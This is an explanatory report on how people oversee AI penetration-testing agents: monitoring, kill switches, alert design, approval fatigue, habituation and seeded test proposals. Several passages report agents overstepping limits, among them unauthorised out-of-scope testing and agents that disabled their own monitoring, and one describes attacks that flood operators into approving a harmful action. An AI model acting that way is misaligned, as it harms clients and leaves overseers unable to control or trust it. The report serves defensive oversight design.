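Another study comes closer to measuring how carefully people examine a model's suggestions. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant to competitors in a live capture-the-flag contest, where people solve security puzzles that each hide a piece of text called a flag. The assistant ran on Claude models that are now more than a year old. According to the version titled *From Assistance to Autonomy*, 41 of the 95 competitors took part in the study. The researchers collected 2,299 messages from 38 of them. The assistant proposed commands and code, which competitors ran on their own machines before pasting back the output, much as the first operators of PentestGPT did.

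Before the contest, most competitors said they preferred to understand a command fully before running it. During the contest, the median time between a suggested command and the message with its output was 23 seconds. That included copying the command, running it and pasting the result, which left little time for reading. When the assistant offered a next step and the competitor agreed, the median delay was 14 seconds. Competitors rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands.

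That last figure comes from chat logs, which would not show a rejection if a competitor silently ignored a command. Tang and colleagues also generally report such rates as a median across participants, which can hide a few people who refused more often. Working quickly may have been sensible, because a bad command in a contest usually wastes a few minutes and cannot slow down a client's tills or accidentally scan a neighbouring company. The gap between what people said they would do and what they did carries over to penetration testing, so a survey in which testers say they review every command is weak evidence that they do.

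The puzzles' writer read six of the logs in detail and thought that competitors often just relayed information between the assistant and the machine. Those with little expertise pursued its wrong approach for a long time. Stronger players gave it information it could not otherwise get, such as that a delay in a server's replies looked deliberate. Their role resembles that of the operator who knows that a server is fragile, which suggests that people in these systems are useful partly for the information they add, as well as for blocking actions.

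The best agent that Tang and colleagues tested, working alone, scored 4,900 points on the same puzzles, enough for second place among the human teams. It took about four hours and cost $95. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, report a similar result from contests in 2025, where autonomous and mixed entries completed more of the puzzles that need repeated testing than entries with a human in the loop. The teams chose their own way of working, and the organisers gave bonus credit for autonomous designs, so abler teams may have been more likely to choose autonomy.

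The best agent's developers then returned to the five puzzles it had failed, this time watching its progress and stepping in occasionally. They solved two more, which raised the agent's score to 5,700 and put it in first place. On one of these, the agent had used up its whole budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. A person told it to examine the program's file instead, and supplied another file that a firewall had blocked.

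Tang and colleagues present this as a case for occasional human guidance, and the example is convincing within limits. The people helping were the agent's developers, who already knew which puzzles it had failed to solve, and the agent did not get the same number of extra attempts without help for comparison. The contest also awarded points only for captured flags. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, occasional human guidance was associated with deeper access to the network and, in three-quarters of the runs, with unauthorised testing.

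## Watching a test in progress and stopping it

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, testers imposed most of their limits by interrupting the agent without being asked. To interrupt, an operator has to see what the agent is doing, recognise a problem and have a control that works. The EDPS similarly defines human oversight as a person monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. For AI penetration testing, the Cloud Security Alliance asks for both a real-time emergency stop and human approval of ambiguous or high-risk actions, so it treats live monitoring as an addition to approval gates.

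OWASP spreads the rules for monitoring and stopping over several domains of APTS. Graduated autonomy, for example, requires real-time human monitoring (AL-008) and a kill switch and pause (AL-012) from Tier 1. The main rules in human oversight (HO) and safety controls (SC) are:

| Requirement | OWASP's title | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HO-002 | Real-Time Monitoring and Intervention Capability | Must, Tier 1 |
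| HO-006 | Graceful Pause Mechanism with State Preservation | Must, Tier 1 |
| HO-007 | Mid-Engagement Redirect Capability | Must, Tier 1 |
| HO-008 | Immediate Kill Switch with State Dump | Must, Tier 1 |
| HO-009 | Multi-Operator Kill Switch Authority and Handoff | Must, Tier 2 |
| HO-015 | Real-Time Activity Monitoring and Multi-Channel Notification | Must, Tier 1 |
| HO-016 | Alert Fatigue Mitigation and Smart Aggregation | Should, Tier 2 |
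| SC-009 | Kill Switch | Must, Tier 1 |
| SC-010 | Health Check Monitoring, Threshold Adjustment, and Automatic Halt | Must, Tier 1 |
| SC-017 | External Watchdog and Operator Notification | Must, Tier 2 |

A Tier 1 platform must therefore let someone watch, pause, redirect and kill a test, but it doesn't need an external watchdog.

### What the operator sees

Suppose the operator of the retailer's test approved the 02:00 scan of the backup server after all. Three minutes later, the platform might have this information:

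| Information | Example at 02:03 | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Service scan, 50 attempts a second | The software that launches the tools |
| Target | 192.0.2.90 | Network traffic |
| Result so far | Four services found | Raw tool output |
| Scope check | Address, rate and hours allowed | The scope checker |
| Health of the target | Replies take 210 milliseconds, usually 80 | Separate health checks |

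None of this comes from the agent's own account. In the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, coding agents usually carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

OWASP's *Input threats*, which covers AI systems in general, suggests logging the tool, its settings, the target, the caller's identity and whether a human approved the call. It also suggests identifiers that link the steps of a chain. The display can use these to group the backup scan with the two web pages that led to it, so that an operator watching several agents doesn't see their actions mixed together in time order.

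A useful screen would put the running actions at the top, with the combined rate and the time left before 04:00, and keep the full feed one click away.

For SC-010, OWASP suggests checking critical machines every 30 seconds, production machines every 60 seconds and non-production machines every five minutes. A check can be a web request, a ping or a database query. If a check fails or takes more than twice its usual time, the platform escalates. The backup server took 210 milliseconds to respond, which is over its limit of 160, so the platform escalates.

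The usual response time depends on the hour. If someone measured the 80 milliseconds in the afternoon, the nightly backup might trigger an alert even with no test running. Health checks also detect only harm that affects how a machine responds. A payment company's database may respond just as quickly while an agent reads records it has no permission to see.

### Which events should raise an alert

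At 30 actions a minute, the feed gains a line every two seconds, so the platform has to pick out the events that need a person:

- traffic to an address outside the authorised scope, which means that the scope check has failed
- repeated proposals for the same out-of-scope target
- a tested machine that slows down or stops answering
- a combined rate or finishing time close to the agreed limit
- a change to the monitoring settings, or a gap in the monitoring data

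A single refused proposal can simply go into the log, because the scope check worked.

Some events should stop the test automatically. OWASP's suggestions include five failed health checks in a row, an error rate above 10% for 60 seconds, and a running risk total above its limit. The five-check rule is slow for less important machines because the fifth failure comes four to five check intervals after a machine goes down. That is at most two and a half minutes for a critical machine but 20 to 25 minutes for a non-production one. Under OWASP's defaults, the platform escalates at the first failure, so a person may be able to act sooner.

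False alerts are a drawback of monitoring. Checking all 100 of the retailer's addresses every 60 seconds for six hours takes 36,000 checks. If one in a thousand is slow by chance, the operator gets 36 false alerts, or one every 10 minutes. Waiting for two slow replies in a row would remove most of them but delay a genuine alert by a minute.

Grouping related alerts avoids that delay. If four servers slow down because they share a stock database, one alert can name all four. HO-016 recommends "smart aggregation", presumably of this kind. But a platform that combines every network warning could hide the one about the payment company's server.

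Alerts about single events can still miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole run so far for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards and caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. It judged the missed actions low in severity. OpenAI doesn't report a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, and it built the monitor for its own internal use of a long-running model, not for penetration testing.

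### How much happens before a stop

The agent keeps working while the operator reacts. If it works at a steady rate, then:

actions completed before a stop = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose the agent takes 30 actions a minute. The operator needs 45 seconds to notice a problem and 40 to decide what to do, and the platform needs five seconds to halt. That is 90 seconds, so the agent takes another 45 actions before it stops. The table shows what happens if the designers change one thing at a time.

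| Design choice | Term it reduces | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 45 |
| Limit the agent to 10 actions a minute | Action rate | 15 |
| Add an alert, so that noticing takes 15 seconds | Time to notice | 30 |
| Agree on stopping rules beforehand, so that deciding takes 10 seconds | Time to decide | 30 |
| Pause automatically while the operator decides | Time to decide | 25 |
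| Make the kill switch work in two seconds | Time to halt | About 44 |

With these numbers, a faster kill switch hardly helps, because the person takes 85 of the 90 seconds. An automatic pause helps much more and in effect turns the alert into an approval gate. But if each of the 36 false alerts pauses the whole test for two minutes, the retailer loses 72 minutes of a six-hour window.

The platform can limit that loss by pausing work only on the machine in trouble. APTS calls this a network-level circuit breaker (SC-012) and requires it from Tier 2. OWASP suggests the platform stop traffic to the slow machine, wait, and send one light health check before resuming.

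Counting actions can understate how much the AI does, since one action may be a long scan. At 50 attempts a second, a scan makes 4,500 attempts in 90 seconds. Stopping a test quickly does little to limit an action that does all its harm at once, such as deleting a database. Those actions need human approval before they run, or an outright ban.

### Pausing, redirecting and killing

The three controls leave different things behind on the client's machines.

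| Control | What happens to the agent | What may remain on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops acting but keeps its record and plan | Test accounts, changed settings and open connections |
| Redirect | Continues with a new instruction | Anything left from the work it abandoned |
| Kill | Ends, after the platform saves a copy of its state if it can | Test accounts and half-finished changes, which the agent can no longer undo |

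A pause has to stop the tools as well as the model. If the platform only stops asking the model for proposals, a scanner that is already running will continue. The same problem can arise when an operator redirects the agent. An operator who tells it to leave the backup server and work on the web shop may assume that the scan of 192.0.2.90 has ended, when it is still running alongside the new work.

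Resuming needs fresh checks, as a late approval does, because the agreed hours may have ended during the pause.

For SC-009, OWASP suggests a kill switch with two phases. The platform stops starting new actions within five seconds but lets requests in progress finish. Within 60 seconds, it closes every connection and cleans up. This is reasonable when a sudden stop could leave a client's system in a bad state, but it is too slow for overreach, when the operator needs a control that cuts the network connection at once. If the platform counts a whole scan as one request in progress, a scan of the payment company's server could make another 3,000 attempts before the second phase ends it.

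OWASP also wants the platform to save evidence, undo changes, write the log and notify people when someone uses the kill switch. These jobs have to run independently, so that a logging fault can't delay the stop. Scope checks should continue until the cleanup is finished, because undoing changes means acting on machines, and an outdated address in a cleanup script could send a command to the wrong company. So OWASP looks wrong to advise ending these checks when the switch is used, on the grounds that there are no new actions to check.

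In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe a live test at a university in which they could stop an agent by killing its process, shutting down the machine it ran on, or cutting that machine's network connection. Even cutting the connection may not be enough once an agent has reached the client's internal network, because a scan it started from one of the client's own servers can keep running. The client's staff may have to stop that scan themselves.

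More than one person should therefore be able to stop a test (covered in HO-009). It is sensible to let any of them stop it but only the operator or someone senior restart it, because a needless stop loses some testing time, while a needless restart may repeat the harm.

### Keeping logs and stop controls out of the agent's reach

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A penetration-testing agent could do something similar without trying to escape oversight. It might delete the log when the operator tells it to free up disk space, or switch off the stream of monitoring data when told to reduce network traffic.

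Telling the agent to leave the monitoring alone is weak protection, since it may misread the instruction or lose it during a long session. The platform should send each log entry to a separate machine as soon as it is written, using an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The stop control should also work from outside, by cutting off the agent's machine or its network access. OWASP warns against enforcing boundaries in the agent's own runtime (the software environment it runs in), because the agent can remove the enforcement code or find a way around it.

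A missing signal should also count as a warning. The external watchdog in SC-017 is a separate system that regularly contacts the testing platform. OWASP suggests that if the platform doesn't respond for five minutes, the watchdog should alert the person in charge of incidents and the client through another channel, such as text messages. If the agent is still running, it can complete 150 actions in that time. A network gateway that blocked the agent's traffic after 10 seconds without a signal would allow about five actions. It would also halt some tests because of brief faults, but that is usually less harmful than letting an unmonitored agent continue.

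Tier 1 requires neither the watchdog nor isolated logs, so a buyer of a Tier 1 product should ask where the kill switch runs and whether it still works when the rest of the platform has crashed. Someone also has to confirm that a stop took effect. The client's network logs are good evidence, because they show whether traffic from the tester's addresses has stopped.

### Watching several agents

An operator who supervises several agents has less time for each. Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a formula called fan-out:

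fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before turning to another. If each agent can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one operator can handle at most 10 ÷ 2 + 1, or six agents. While one of them works alone, the operator can spend two minutes on each of the other five.

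One person could manage at most six agents on a perfect schedule. In practice, an agent may need help while the operator is busy with another. If the times vary at random around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives a mean wait of nearly three minutes with six agents and about 45 seconds with three. An agent that continues at 30 actions a minute while it waits would complete about 85 actions in the longer wait and 23 in the shorter one.

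Simultaneous alerts make the waits longer. If all six agents raise an alert together, the last alert waits 10 minutes, during which its agent can complete 300 actions. This is a realistic case because agents testing the same client may all depend on one overloaded database.

In a penetration test, the 10 minutes of neglect time should be how long an agent can work safely unattended. An unattended robot may just become less useful, but an agent can scan the wrong company within seconds, so for some tasks the safe time is zero. If the platform pauses each agent that needs attention, a long queue wastes testing time but does much less harm.

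### How often people intervene

The best figures on interruption come from a study of the coding agent Claude Code, which Anthropic published in February 2026 and jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work in response to a message), compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions.

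In a summary that CFA UK reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop reviewing each action and intervene when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, saying that these users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

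The rise doesn't show that experienced users watch more carefully. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of Anthropic's study, also notes that manual approval is the default, so some of the change may be users adjusting their settings as they learn the product. The figures don't show how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented or how many got through.

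Interruption often seems to come too late. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, so if a user needs 90 seconds to notice a problem, decide and stop the turn, more than half of all turns would finish first.

gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have had fewer problems to correct, or they may have been paying less attention, and a count of interventions can't show which.

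The university test is closer to a real engagement. Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with 10 security professionals on a live network of about 8,000 machines. A member of the research team watched each agent's session throughout and could end it. These monitors were computer science students with security experience, and the university's IT staff had trained them beforehand. Meanwhile, someone from the IT department watched the network logs and the condition of the systems.

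The people monitoring the test had a written definition of the out-of-scope and unsafe activity they were to stop. Out-of-scope activity meant contact with any system not on the listed subnets, including those of outside suppliers and cloud providers. Unsafe activity included service outages, account lockouts and permanent damage to data. The monitors saw neither kind of activity from the AI agents or the human testers.

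That result is much better than in Yu and colleagues' experiment, where 15 of 20 assisted testers went out of scope. The comparison is weak, though, because the models, networks and tasks all differed. Only two agent runs lasted as long as 16 hours, both with the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS. If half of such runs went out of scope, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both stayed in scope. Because the watchers had nothing to stop, the study also couldn't measure how quickly they would have reacted.

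Human supervision was also unusually extensive. Two people watched from different sides, and the IT staff, who knew about the test, manually allowed some flagged actions that the university's defences would normally have blocked. Yet ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, averaging 2.82, so even someone watching a single session sometimes had to follow several streams of work.

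## Whether operators stay attentive when prompts are frequent

Testing whether monitors like those at the university would notice a harmful action requires showing people a bad proposal and counting how many refuse it. Anthropic ran such an experiment with Claude Code and published the results in August 2026.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment made for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

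The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, the second model in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Testers approved 800 commands that the reviewer blocked and refused six that it allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
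| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the human tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, a catch rate of 89.6%. This is only slightly higher than the reviewer's 89.0% alone.

The testers also did worst where the reviewer most needed help. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 that it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands presumably looked harmless to both. Operators can help more when they know something that the model doesn't, but these testers were working on somebody else's practice project and had little such knowledge.

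Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was randomized. Testers who click through prompts quickly may have reached 50 more often than those who read them.

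The low catch rate at the start of a session matters more than the later decline. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, but 874 would still have got through, so shorter sessions alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

Participants in the experiment may have been less careful than a penetration tester would be. The files weren't their own, and they may have guessed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, whereas a penetration tester who scans the wrong company may face legal trouble. Anthropic also doesn't report how often participants refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how many of the 143 refusals came from recognising the danger. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results in a post announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default.

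Real operators might therefore do much better than 13.6%, but they would need to do more than six times better to match the reviewer's 89%. That 89% also comes from coding commands and may not hold for scans and logins. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What approval rates leave out

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same post. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

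Plans may well get more scrutiny. Users see a plan before the work starts, when changes are easy to make, and it is usually in ordinary language. They also see far fewer plans than commands, and some ask for a plan because they want to review it. But plans may also be wrong more often. A plan for a new feature involves many choices on which the user may have an opinion, whereas a command that runs the existing tests involves almost none. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a revision. Without knowing how many plans and commands deserved rejection, nobody can tell how much of the gap in rejection rates comes from attention.

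The same difficulty affects any approval rate. Let p be the share of proposals that are bad, c the catch rate, and f the share of harmless proposals that the operator refuses. Then:

rejection rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

A log of approvals and refusals gives the rejection rate, but many combinations of the other three values produce the same rate. Suppose two operators each review 1,000 proposals, 10 of them bad.

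| | Careful operator | Careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals refused, out of 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless proposals refused, out of 990 | 21 | 29 |
| All refusals | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) |

If 1% of proposals are bad, a perfect operator would approve 99%. Two operators can both approve 97% even though one catches 90% of the bad proposals and the other catches 10%. A rising approval rate can therefore mean that operators have stopped reading the proposals or that the agent has improved.

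The 97% figure also omits prompts that users have turned off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. The people most tired of prompts probably contribute the fewest answers to the average. To judge how closely someone supervised a penetration test, a client needs to know how often the operator turned prompts off, as well as how often they approved actions.

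### What practitioners say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use coding agents and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
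| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The researchers think the reported share of people who have become less careful is probably too low, because people may not notice or admit it. Other answers also suggest that some respondents overstated how careful they are. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The sample came from the researchers' contacts, online communities and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to answer.

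Most respondents said they look harder at dangerous requests, but most of Anthropic's testers approved one. The two groups contained different people, so this doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong about themselves. Some interviewees also said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment, which is where Anthropic's testers were working. This is another reason to expect more care on a client's live network.

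The interviewees gave mostly practical reasons for reading less. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which cancels out the time the agent saves. Another stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. A third described almost abandoning review when work was due in three hours. An operator with an hour left before a 04:00 deadline would feel similar pressure.

### Decision times

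Platforms can record how long an operator takes to answer, which seems more objective than asking operators how attentive they are. Very short times can indicate inattention. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treated rejections of a coding assistant's suggestions within 0.3 seconds as blind dismissals, because pilot studies had consistently found that rejections this fast were blind. The better of the two prompts for the retailer's backup scan has about 90 words and takes over 20 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so an operator who approves it in two seconds hasn't read it all.

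Long response times are much weaker evidence about attention, because they include time the operator spends on other things, such as answering email. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Inline comments per review fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest work, and the median time from submission to review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

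The elapsed time for these reviews more than tripled, but a growing queue explains this better than greater care does, since the reviewers wrote less about each change. It is less clear whether they had become careless. The agents' code may have improved over the seven months, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. The approval rate for human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

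Recorded response times sometimes include cases where no person made a decision. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, some of the slowest rejections came from an agent that closed its own proposals after a period without activity. A penetration-testing platform that counts timeouts as refusals would likewise record decisions that no operator made.

Spending longer on a review doesn't guarantee a better decision, even when people are reading throughout. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took longer with the log than with the CCL screen, but they approved somewhat more of the bad proposals with the log.

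### Habituation to repeated warnings

Attention declines partly through habituation, a weakening of the response to something after repeated exposure, which happens without any decision to be careless. A person forms a mental model of a warning when they first see it. When a later warning looks similar, they rely on that model and look less closely at the new warning.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments that measured how attention to repeated warnings changed over days and weeks. In the first, 15 people viewed security warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days, seeing each warning four times a day. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell with repetition. An eye tracker recorded an average of 9.1 fixations (places where the eyes paused) per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight,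 but not enough to offset the decline.

The other experiment measured what people did. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps. They were told to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had to pass a quiz on the list before starting. The 55 students whose warning always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% by the end. The other 47 saw a warning whose appearance kept changing, and their rate fell from 87% to 76%.

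The students saw fewer than five warnings a day. Thirty prompts a night in a penetration test is well above that, so cutting 600 prompts to 30 reduces the exposure, but not to a level that Vance and colleagues found safe. More than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, so the decline can't have been due to a lack of bad requests. Some students may have grown bored with the study, or reasoned that earlier risky apps had done them no harm. An operator whose approvals have all turned out well could reason the same way.

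The students started at 87%, far above the 17% of Anthropic's testers early in a session. The two groups differed in many ways, one being that the students knew exactly what they had to reject. That suggests giving operators a short written list of actions to reject before the test begins, such as "any scan of the till servers before closing time", though nobody has tested this with approval prompts.

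Vance and colleagues also tabulate earlier experiments. In one from 2013, after people had seen a dialog many times in quick succession, only 14% immediately noticed that its contents had changed. In a 2014 follow-up, showing the dialog more frequently cut the share who noticed to about a third. In a 2007 experiment, people in risky situations ignored a warning less often when its buttons changed position at random. This result supports the random order that OWASP's advisory practice HO-A02 suggests for high-impact actions.

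A later brain-scan study, *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020), again found weaker responses to repeated warnings. Several of its researchers had worked on the 2018 study, so it is not a fully independent replication.

Varying the design of an approval prompt is easy, but moving the target would slow down even careful operators, who can check it quickly when it is always on the top line. A platform could vary the colour, border or animation, as Vance and colleagues did, and leave the target, rate and hours in fixed places.

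Attackers may also cause habituation on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to induce approval fatigue. In a penetration test, text on a target server could lead the agent to make dozens of harmless proposals before a harmful one. Pausing the test when prompts reach an hourly limit would at least make such a flood visible.

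### Missing what rarely appears

People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for forbidden objects in simulated baggage X-rays. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold.

Professionals doing their normal work show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The comparison isn't perfect, because the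 radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. But people would normally take more care over patients they believe are real, so this difference is unlikely to explain the result.

People are also more likely to miss types of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In a penetration test, bad proposals might make up 1% of the total, while each kind, such as a scan that collides with a backup, appears only once in several tests.

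In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated two possible causes of missed rare targets. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. Criterion is how much evidence they need before they report a target. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity hardly changed (0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals didn't differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that some studies that found small shifts may have gone unpublished, so the true shift could be smaller than 1.80.

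If this carries over to approval prompts, a tired operator who approves the backup scan may be able to spot the problem with it but no longer expect one. Changing that expectation might help more than teaching them more about dangerous scans.

Feedback can strengthen the expectation. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback nearly always confirmed that there had been no target. Operators get similar feedback each time an approved scan finishes without trouble.

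The comparison with X-ray screening calls for caution because finding a knife in an X-ray is visual search, whereas judging a proposal is closer to sorting items into categories. Caruso and colleagues note that in some sorting tasks without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people start to count milder cases as targets. An operator who hasn't seen a bad proposal for hours might therefore start refusing harmless ones.

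Results from approval experiments loosely fit the X-ray pattern. Half of the proposals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were bad, and reviewers who saw only a short description caught 45% of the bad ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day in which 7 of 18 actions went too far, and those who approved each action separately caught about 60% of these (142 of 238). Anthropic's testers each saw one bad command among their ordinary prompts, and they caught 13.6% of these commands. The experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and prompts, so rarity may explain only part of the difference in catch rates.

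### Trusting the agent's suggestion

Automation bias can affect even the first prompt, unlike habituation and rarity, so it may explain some of the approvals early in the sessions of Anthropic's experiment. Testers could also have brought habits from earlier work with coding agents, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The standard review of the subject is by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010). Hossain and colleagues cite it to support the point that people rely too heavily on a summary they can't verify. The EDPS describes an experiment that measured such over-reliance, in which an AI's wrong suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms.

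Inattention gets worse when an agent has a good record, because people then have a sound reason to check less. In the practitioner survey, 31.8% said they oversee an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. This is sensible only as long as the agent's future tasks resemble its past ones.

Explanations don't reliably help. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make checking easier, and that one interface helped people find an agent's errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. In their own study, reviewers were better at judging their own accuracy when they had more evidence. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, where lower is better. Reviewers with the short description scored 0.210, not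 much better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Those with the evidence arranged around a consequence scored 0.143.

Habituation and automation bias need different remedies. A break or a change of operator at 01:00 might counter habituation, although Vance and colleagues measured recovery over a day, not an hour. Changing operators would not reduce automation bias if the new operator trusts the agent just as much. To measure automation bias separately, researchers could show the same proposals to two groups of fresh operators and include the agent's recommendation for only one group.

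### Seeded proposals

A platform can measure the catch rate directly by inserting proposals known to be bad, such as Anthropic's swapped command, and counting how many the operator refuses. An ordinary approval log doesn't allow this count because it doesn't show which proposals were bad.

The items have to resemble the bad proposals that reach a person. A scan of the payment company's server at 192.0.2.180 would be a poor choice for the retailer's test, because the scope check should refuse it before any prompt appears. Better items would be a scan of the backup server at 02:00, or a fourth simultaneous scan that breaks the agreed limit. If the operator approves one, the platform must discard it, record the answer and tell the operator it was a test. The agent should never see the item, and the client's audit trail should clearly mark it as a test.

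The number of items limits what anyone can conclude. The usual 95% margin of error for a catch rate c measured with n items is:

margin = 1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) ÷ n)

With 100 items and a catch rate of 50%, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between about 40% and 60%. With 20 items, the margin is about 22 points. Measuring a decline takes more data: for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, the drop Anthropic reported, a company would need roughly 105 items early in its sessions and another 105 late.

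If each test included two seeded proposals among 30 real prompts, an operator who runs one test a week would need 50 tests, or about a year, to answer 100 seeded proposals. Five operators could answer 100 in 10 weeks, but their combined rate would hide differences between them. One person's answers also tend to resemble each other, so the true margin of error would be wider than the formula gives.

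An operator who refuses everything can score well on catch rate alone. Evans and colleagues added 50 normal mammograms along with the 50 cancers so they could also count false alarms. A platform could count them by seeding harmless proposals, or by having a second person review a sample of the operator's refusals.

Airports routinely use seeded tests. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that a system called Threat Image Projection adds fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. Evans and colleagues suggested a similar audit for mammography, and none of their radiologists reported recognising an added case.

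Seeded items may also improve attention. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among shapes like the letter L. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with known targets and feedback helped the students find more targets in the ordinary trials, with no significant rise in false alarms. This was true whether the extra trials came in one block or at random intervals. Further experiments suggested that the method worked by making targets seem more common, and that it helped mainly with targets like those in the added trials. Operators whose seeded items are all scans that collide with backups may therefore get no better at noticing a misused password.

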